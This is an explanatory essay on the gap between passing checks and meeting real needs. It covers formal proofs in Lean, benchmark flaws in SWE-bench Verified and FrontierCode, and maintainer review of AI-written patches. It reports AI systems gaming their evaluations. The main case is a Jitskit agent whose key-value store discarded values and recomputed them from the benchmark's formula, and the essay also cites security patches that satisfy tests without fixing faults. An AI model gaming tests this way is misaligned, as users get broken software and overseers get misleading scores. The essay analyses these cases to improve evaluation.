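Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for what machine-checked proofs miss in working programs. They studied three research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several computers exchange messages, often to keep copies of the same data. The prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The team read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

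They found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that every program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a photo-sharing client repeated a condition that the code had just tested, so it could never fail |

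The shim layer and the network are part of the verified code's environment, so most of these bugs were false assumptions in W. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one. One bug in Verdi came from the verified code itself, whose memory use the proof did not cover. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed its missing requests ran out of memory and crashed the server helping it catch up.

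Two mistakes together caused the build tool's fault. Someone had packaged the prover, the program that does the logical work in IronFleet's toolchain, with incompatible libraries, so it crashed on launch. The build tool then read the first line of the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the line reporting the crash, so it passed even a program that asserted an obvious falsehood.

The most instructive bug was an omission in IronFleet's specification. A client that gets no answer may send its request again, and an application usually needs the server to carry out the request only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. In their view, the guarantee they had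 set out to prove does not include handling each request only once, and an application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to say so. The proof could not settle this dispute, which was about what users of the system need.

To check a specification before trusting it, the team also tried breaking the program on purpose to see whether the verifier would reject it, and proving consequences of the specification to see whether they were acceptable. They used the second method to prove, from IronFleet's specification and that of a simple counter, that a single operation could leave the counter at any value, which nobody would want. Both methods are forms of requirements validation. They help show what the specification allows, but a person still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

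None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the complex rules the servers follow to agree on their data, although the team searched for such bugs for more than eight months. The team counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems. They warned against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, there is good reason to expect the result, because an error in verified code can survive only if the specification or the tools have a matching error that hides it.

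A test from April 2026 had much the same result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, and proved it correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the program without knowing that it had been verified. In about 105 million runs with distorted inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, where a 156-byte file could specify a size so large that adding 24 bytes to it overflowed and gave 23. The program would then reserve 23 bytes and try to read far more into them. The agent also crashed the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified.

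One of lean-zip's main theorems states that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, or one whose files no other software could open, so the theorem on its own isn't enough for a user who wants smaller files that other people can read.

### Seventeen million lines and one statement

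In mathematics, the product is the proof and S is the theorem's formal statement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he published no version for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

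The statement is short. The zeta function, ζ(*s*), is 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on when the real part of *s* is above 1, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly ½. To know what Alpöge proved, a person has to check the Lean version of that sentence and the definitions it uses, but can leave the rest of the 17 million lines to machines.

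A day after the release, the Lean community declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
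2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built all 175,187 modules and obtained the same exported file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing of Alpöge's. Two independent tools then confirmed that his theorem was identical to it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** The official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it. They ran on the exported file, where any malicious code in the original could not reach them.

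The last three questions are verification, and machines can answer them. The first needs a person who knows what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Here its answer was unusually secure because the experts had finished their work before there was a proof to judge. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement and used the same definitions to prove a classic theorem about prime numbers. That proof is also useful evidence that the definitions are sound, since a badly wrong one would probably have made the theorem impossible to prove.

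The proof meets the needs of mathematicians who only want to know whether the hypothesis is true, but those who want to know why it is true have to work from 17 million lines of code. Torres notes that the checks do not explain the proof, and the Lean community said it looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

Buzzard illustrates the danger with a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed.

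This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would lead someone to recheck the statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds and there is no warning.

The work of reading a statement also varies enormously between theorems, as Xena's examples and the Riemann proof show.

| Theorem | Lean code | What a person must read |
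|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A statement that experts had already vetted |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A line or two |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines imported by the file with the statement | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | Statement only | Over 10,000 lines on which the statement relies |

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of it in 2026, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He considered the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. A proof does rule out a definition that describes the wrong group, since the true group would then be missing from the list,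 making the theorem false and unprovable. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and could still be proved.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it did.

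### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem had to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

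Bloom then explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two problem collections of 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier version, but its solution apparently did not help with the harder one. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", so the problem followed from a known result.

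If there was a mistake, it was probably in the 1997 text, not in the Lean code. Bloom accepted the proof as correct for a question that Erdős did ask, and Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle on the problem, thought the Lean statement was faithful to the website or slightly stronger. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation. In the terms used for the vaccine alarm, S matched R, but R may not have matched N, and the kernel could not check that second match.

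The length of the proof was a clue. Buzzard remarked that it was very short, and another participant thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the statement down wrong.

A second Erdős problem needed a similar repair. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728 (2026)*, a write-up of another proof by Aristotle, concerns how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!*k*!. As worded, the problem has a trivial answer, because if *b* = *n* then *k* = *a*, the two products are identical, and *k* can be arbitrarily large. Requiring *a* and *b* to stay below *n* by some fixed proportion rules out this case and leaves an interesting question. The write-up's solution meets the stricter condition comfortably, with both numbers close to *n*/2. A machine could have certified the trivial answer just as readily, so somebody had to recognise that Erdős could not have meant the problem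 as worded.

### Why software is harder

Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof, and its truth does not depend on facts about the world such as what nurses can hear or how runways drain. A new program usually has no agreed statement to prove. Someone has to write its specification, S, often from a vague request, and a program that meets S achieves its purpose only if the assumptions about its environment, W, are true.

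Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of asking an AI to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. An AI model typically writes code for the first reading without mentioning the second. A proof that the code meets a specification of the first reading would not help a user who wanted the second.

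Lahiri uses *intent formalization* to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from a few tests to full logical statements for a proof. He argues that the main obstacle is that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is anything that can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Programmers can test code against a specification, but they have no similar reference for testing the specification itself.

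A partial substitute is to try the specification on examples, which can be done before anyone writes the program. Each example pairs an input with an output that the user considers correct. The specification is *sound* for these examples if it accepts all the correct outputs. Its *completeness* is the share of deliberately altered outputs that it rejects.

Lahiri reports a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it did not require the result to include every common element. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it would accept [2] or an empty list, although the correct result is [2, 3].

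| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] (empty) | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification is sound here but rejects only two of the three wrong outputs. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, so a proof of that program would succeed. The corrected specification also requires the result to contain every element found in both lists. Automated measurement revealed this gap. Across the full evaluation, it revealed three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

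The measure depends on the quality of its examples. If all the examples use lists without repeats, they cannot show whether the user wants repeats kept. The altered outputs also need to resemble mistakes that programmers and AI models make.

AI can do some of the checking. Zhai and colleagues had AI agents write programs, specifications and proofs for 164 small Python tasks, then had another AI audit the results. One proof about splitting text into words relied on a definition of whitespace that covered only four of the 29 characters Python recognises. In a separate trial, the researchers prepared 12 pairs of packages, each with one sound and one defective package. The proofs for all 24 passed verification. One defective package contained an added rule that skipped faulty code and supplied the required answer. The AI auditor caught all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages, though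 with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 76%.

This is encouraging for defects that someone can find by comparing the specification with the task. An auditor cannot discover from the words "remove duplicates" which result the user had in mind. Somebody has to ask, and the TiCoder system, which Lahiri describes, tries to make each question count:

1. The developer types a request, such as "Find the shared elements from two lists."
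2. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. TiCoder looks for tests on which the candidates disagree. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some might return [2] and others [2, 2].
4. It shows the developer a test with a proposed answer, here [2, 2]. The developer replies "Yes", "No" or "Undef", for undefined.
5. TiCoder uses the reply to discard or rank the candidates. A "No" here removes the programs that keep repeats.
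6. The approved tests stay with the project, to catch later changes that break the agreed behaviour.

In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and the developers found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small, and its benchmark problems were shorter and tidier than most real software. But the gain was large given that developers only had to answer a few questions, and it came from asking them what they wanted rather than from a stronger proof.

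TiCoder can't detect a misunderstanding that all its candidate programs share, because no test separates them and the developer is never asked about it. Tests of inputs and outputs also leave out much of W. Even if the developers of the Lifecare pump had correctly approved every test of its arithmetic, a nurse could still have entered the wrong concentration.

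## AI-written patches that pass the tests and are refused by maintainers

Hardly any everyday software is proved correct, so programmers mostly judge AI-written code by running tests on it. AI companies measure progress the same way, and from 2024 until early 2026 their standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 automatically graded programming problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed maintainers of the software patches that had passed the tests, and the maintainers rejected many of them.

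### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug there opens an *issue* describing it. A programmer proposes a fix, called a *pull request*, and a *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the project, decides whether to merge it into the official code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each problem is an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects written in Python. Grading works as follows:

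1. The AI agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code. Its edits are the *patch*.
3. The grader runs tests that came with the human fix. They fail on the old code and must now pass.
4. The grader also runs tests that already passed before the fix, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.
5. A patch that passes every test counts as a solution. A patch that fails any of them gets nothing.

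This is verification against a set of tests. The issue text has to serve as both R and S, the patch is P, and the tests check a sample of the behaviour that S specifies. Users and maintainers of the software do not judge the patch. Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can require less or more than the issue does.

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to the problems, not the patches. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three people checking each one. They threw out 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests, and the benchmark's 500 problems came from the remainder. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that an experienced engineer could do about 90% of the 500 in under an hour each.

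### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 problems. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude had written the patches. The newest of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe agents from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger.

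The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally do. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the patch. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to object if a patch came without new tests, which favored the agents. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the benchmark's tests.

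Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The reviewers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the score that fully acceptable work would get, and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it:

normalised rate = observed rate ÷ 0.68

An agent with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%. The human patches had all passed the automatic tests, so METR divided the test scores by 100%, which leaves them unchanged.

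On average, the test scores were 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) above the normalised ones. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, which normalisation raises to 33%. METR says roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, but the normalised averages suggest closer to two in five.

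Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if the reviewers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If *g* is the share of good patches, an observed rate of 34% means that 0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.34, so *g* is about 41%, not the 50% that division gives. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. That uncertainty alone could put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points, though even 16 would be substantial. METR's standard error does not include the uncertainty in the baseline.

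The maintainers' objections went beyond small details. Even when METR loosened the standard and counted any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores. METR also estimated the length of task that each agent could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

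The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR also cautions that the gap does not show a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's objections and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. Feedback helped in a later experiment by Gupta (2026), *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which ten coding agents received chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. When Gupta told the agents once that a failed request was wrong and let them make one repair, completion rose from 51% to 59%. Maintainers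 usually explain what is wrong, which ought to help more.

### What the refusals had in common with earlier failures

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. The gaps defined earlier explain how each kind of patch could have passed.

| Maintainer's reason | Why the tests still passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The patch does not solve the problem | No test tried a case that the issue covers | Evaluation gap |
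| The patch breaks other code | No test in the benchmark protected that behaviour | Evaluation gap if the project had specified the behaviour, otherwise requirement gap |
| The code is poor, for instance verbose or unlike the rest of the project | The tests run the code but do not assess how it is written | Evaluation gap if the project had a written rule, otherwise requirement gap |

A patch that leaves the problem unsolved is a failure of verification, because it violates S and better tests would catch it. Security fixes are especially prone to this, because an attacker will look for the case that the tests omit. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models from 2026 patch six serious vulnerabilities (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models often blocked only some of the ways to attack, or added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying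 fault.

SWE-bench Verified can accept a patch that breaks other parts of a project, because it runs only the test files that the human fix changed. Brand and Denain cite researchers who ran the projects' complete test suites and found that some AI-written patches had caused this kind of damage.

Complaints about style are the hardest to classify. If a project's guidelines limit the length of a function, the limit is part of S, and a program can enforce it. But many conventions exist only in the maintainers' heads and in the existing code, so contributors have to learn them by reading the code. A correct patch can also be a burden if it is long, because someone has to review and maintain the extra lines. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that agents' patches on this benchmark were consistently longer than the human fixes.

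The mix of reasons for refusal differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus passed many tests that earlier models had failed, with patches whose only fault was poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and the test scores did not reflect most of that improvement.

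### Whether a maintainer's review is validation

A maintainer can refuse a patch for reasons that nobody wrote down, so a reviewer compares the patch with the project's needs and not just with its written specification. One of those needs is code that people can understand and change. For that need, review is validation in the full sense, because the maintainers are those people and reading a patch is how they use the code.

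The maintainer stands in for everyone else who depends on the software. A biologist who uses scikit-learn to classify cells never sees the code, but she cares whether the results are right and her old scripts still run. An experienced maintainer can predict much of this from reading a patch, but reading it doesn't test the software in use. Similarly, the FDA would not accept a senior nurse's review of the drawings as validation of an infusion pump. METR's reviewers had even less information than maintainers usually do, because they were looking at old issues without the project's automatic checks.

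Much of what maintainers do in a review is also verification. When they notice that a patch misses a case described in the issue, they are checking it against S by eye. Expert acceptance therefore combines verification and validation, and a single yes or no does not show which one a patch failed. METR's data is useful here because METR asked for reasons.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI gave an example when it introduced SWE-bench Verified. A user of scikit-learn had asked why a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was obsolete, worded exactly as the maintainers had agreed while discussing the fix. The agent never saw that discussion, so it had almost no chance of passing.

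OpenAI's screening was supposed to remove such problems, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 problems were all sound. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% the year before.

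In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read the type labels in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue did not mention, so a patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description did not mention. The human fix for one SymPy problem had resolved three issues, but the agent received the text of only one. In both examples, the grader compared P with a specification that the agent did not have.

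METR's maintainers looked at some failed patches for 27 issues and found only one case where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model kept failing, and an agent can write a bad patch for a problem whose tests are also bad. Still, METR counted all failed patches as refusals, so any valid ones among them would make the true acceptance rate higher than it reported.

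Models can also pass flawed tests by remembering details from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and the Django version that introduced it, both of which it had learned in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

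OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Human engineers named thin tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Thin tests may be easier to miss because the reviewer has to think of a test that isn't there.

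A benchmark that fails some good patches and passes some bad ones might produce a reasonable average, because the two kinds of error can partly cancel out, but the grade on any particular patch would be unreliable.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the question METR had asked its reviewers, which was whether a maintainer would merge the patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write its tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines, and has to work out the rest from the code.

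No maintainer looks at the finished patch. The grader applies their criteria automatically, in several ways:

- It runs hidden tests. For complex tasks, an AI model first adapts the tests to the names used in the patch, so a function that isn't called `get_annotation` need not fail.
- It builds the project and runs its formatting checks.
- It runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken code has not detected the bug.
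- It checks that the patch stays within set limits on which files it touches and how much it changes.
- It has an AI model review the patch against written criteria for matters such as readability.

The maintainers classify some of the criteria as *blockers*, meaning that they would not merge a patch that fails one. Such a patch scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. If an agent tries a task five times and three of its patches clear the blockers, each meeting 80% of the weighted criteria, its average score is 48%, although 60% of its patches were acceptable. The average score therefore tends to be lower than the share of patches that a maintainer would supposedly merge.

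Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also put more weight on "thoroughness", meaning conditions that an agent should infer. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI had counted tests of unstated requirements as flaws. The two positions are consistent only if a competent contributor could have inferred the requirement from the code, and someone has to judge that for every task.

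| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with METR's because the tasks are harder and the scoring differs. But they show that when agents have to infer some of the requirements, even the best of these agents often produce work that doesn't meet the maintainers' criteria.

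Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it also trains SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. SWE-2 scored 26 points lower on the new version of the benchmark than on the old one, but Kimi K3 dropped about as much, so the drop doesn't suggest that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark. SWE-2 was 5.8 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the old version and 6.2 ahead on the new one, so whatever Cognition's training added carried over to the new tasks.

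### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grade

One of the original tasks shows that written criteria can capture much of a maintainer's judgement. The agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the others straight to the error stream. The output is identical today because `LOG_WARNING` writes to the same stream, but if somebody later redirects the function to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The patch makes a false or at least fragile assumption about the future code. No test of present behaviour can detect this small model gap, but the maintainers' criteria made it a blocker.

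Once the criteria are in writing, though, checking a patch against them is verification. The maintainers' needs have become a longer and better S, like the document N′ that the hospital ward might write about its vaccines. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies the criteria. That is true only if the criteria cover everything that could be wrong with a future patch, and a maintainer reading a real patch can object to something that has never come up before.

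Cognition tries to find the omissions in advance. Each task's author tries to get a bad solution past the grader, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes an unusual but valid solution to check whether it wrongly fails. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere they give the same figure for both false passes and false failures. Some gaps will remain, and they matter more once developers train agents to score well, since an agent may learn to exploit its tests.

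The benchmark also grades patches without the discussion that can happen in a real review. In practice, the maintainer of the warnings program could leave a one-line comment and have a corrected patch within minutes, but in the benchmark the same fault scores zero. Discussion can also change the requirements. The scikit-learn maintainers did not know the wording of their warning until they had talked about the fix, so they worked out part of R during the review. Fixed criteria can include the result of such a discussion, but they leave no room for a new one.

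Using an AI model for some of the judgement adds another weakness. When Gupta asked coding agents whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. FrontierCode limits this weakness by checking correctness mainly with tests and asking the AI reviewer narrower questions about quality. An AI model can probably judge whether a patch reuses an existing function more reliably than whether the whole patch works.

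Automatic grading is more consistent than METR's reviewers, who refused about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged. Fixed criteria apply the same standard to every patch, at any hour and at low cost. But they also make one maintainer's preferences permanent, including any that a colleague would have overruled. A project's past decisions are an imperfect guide too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the fix the project merged, and during its checks an AI agent found a security hole in one of the merged fixes.

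Cognition could use METR's method to measure what the automatic grade misses. It could give maintainers a mix of human patches and AI-written patches that cleared every blocker, without saying which are which, and count how many they refuse and why. Ideally, the patches would come from projects whose maintainers did not write the criteria.

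## A database that stored nothing: one agent and a fixed test

Some developers let an agent see its test scores and try again, sometimes dozens of times. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this when they asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each piece of data (the value) under a label (the key) and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values.

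### How the store became faster

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, the software that ran the experiment. It starts from three written cards covering the requirements, the hardware and the expected workload. One AI agent plans a design and another writes the code. Tests check the code, and a benchmark measures how many operations it completes per second. A third agent interprets the scores, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times.

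The benchmark did not use real data. It computed each value from the key and a small seed, using a fixed formula. After about 12 rounds without progress, the agent produced a store that used the same formula:

1. When a client writes a value, the store keeps a 16-byte seed and discards the value.
2. When a client reads the value, the store runs the benchmark's formula on the seed.
3. The test compares the result with the bytes originally written. They match, so the store passes.

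The speed came from saving memory. In Liu and colleagues' example workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes total 25 GB, but the store may use only 8 GB of memory. A store that keeps the actual values therefore has to fetch much of its data from disk. The seeds take up 4 GB, so they fit in memory.

A human reviewer, surprised by the sudden gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. Anyone who saved a photograph would have got back meaningless bytes.

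Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells the story from a talk by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, and says that the agent had stopped storing data. This is slightly overstated, because the store kept the seeds. The description better fits another of Jitskit's programs, which kept a single bit per key and made up the value on every read, for a reported 37-fold gain.

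### The missing requirement and the predictable data

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper on why tested software fails, the same group (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the store as its main example. They trace the store's failure to two faults. The first is a requirement gap, because nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The second is a model gap, because the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. They argue that repairing one fault leaves the other, so R needs the missing requirement and the benchmark needs less predictable values.

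This is true, but the two repairs would have very different effects on the seed store.

| Repair | Effect on the seed store | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Require the store to keep arbitrary values, but test with the old data | It still passes, because the tests see only the returned bytes | Somebody has to read the code to find the violation |
| Test with unpredictable values, but leave R alone | It fails, because no formula can reproduce random bytes | R still permits other stores that lose data |

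The problem remaining in the second row occurred in some of Jitskit's later designs, which assumed that every value had the size given on the card and cut or padded any that didn't. Such a store would return random 100-byte values correctly but corrupt a 5,000-byte one. Testing with unpredictable data of a single size would never reveal this, but testers given a requirement to keep values of any size would know to check for it.

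The storage requirement may not have been missing. The example card in Liu and colleagues' paper specifies that each read returns the last value written. Taken literally, that rules out the seed store, which would return the wrong bytes for almost any real value. On this reading, R was adequate and only the data was at fault. If the designers knew that real values would vary but tested too few kinds, the fault might be an evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues instead treat the predictable values as part of the assumed environment, W, which makes the fault a model gap. Either way, the testers need to add hidden randomness to the values, as Liu and colleagues recommend.

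Two other cases distinguish the gaps more clearly. Krentsel and colleagues cite one in which an optimizer had to balance work among the "experts", the specialised parts of an AI model. It improved its score by sending some experts no work. More realistic data would not have helped, because the stated objective did not require it to use every expert.

The other case is only a model gap. Jitskit was building a store for a set of requests recorded at Meta, and the test software had renumbered the keys as closely packed integers. The agent used each key directly as a position in a list, skipping the usual step of calculating a position from the key. This made the store 17% faster, but with ordinary keys, such as names, two keys could get the same position and the store would return the wrong data. Whether the shortcut is a cheat or good engineering depends on W. Liu and colleagues add that if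 a customer's keys really are packed integers, somebody should record that on the workload card, and the shortcut is then legitimate.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Krentsel and colleagues build a general framework on these cases. They use W for the real world and R for both R and S, but the letters here keep their earlier meanings. In the *inner loop*, people fix R, S, W and an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a reviewer or a proof checker. The agent revises P until the evaluator accepts it. Even when the evaluator is a proof checker, no change to P can bring R closer to the need, N, or W closer to the real environment.

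The *outer loop* revises what the inner loop holds fixed. It starts when evidence weakens confidence in the product, such as a complaint from a user or a suspicious gain in speed. The team then:

1. preserves the evidence needed to reproduce the behaviour
2. works out whether the fault lies in P, the requirements, the assumptions, the evaluator or a safeguard
3. revises whatever was at fault
4. runs the inner loop again
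5. releases the result gradually, with conditions for stopping and a tested way to go back

For the seed store, Krentsel and colleagues would add the storage requirement, make the benchmark's values unpredictable, and possibly install a monitor that compares returned values with the originals. They would then release the new store, starting with a small group.

A smaller repair shows why it helps to revise the documents as well as the product. Liu and colleagues once specified a memory budget of 8 GB. The first workable store used all of it while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test's start. The team added a line about spare memory to the card, and the same agent then left about 15% free. If they had only patched the store, the next one built from that card could have had the same fault.

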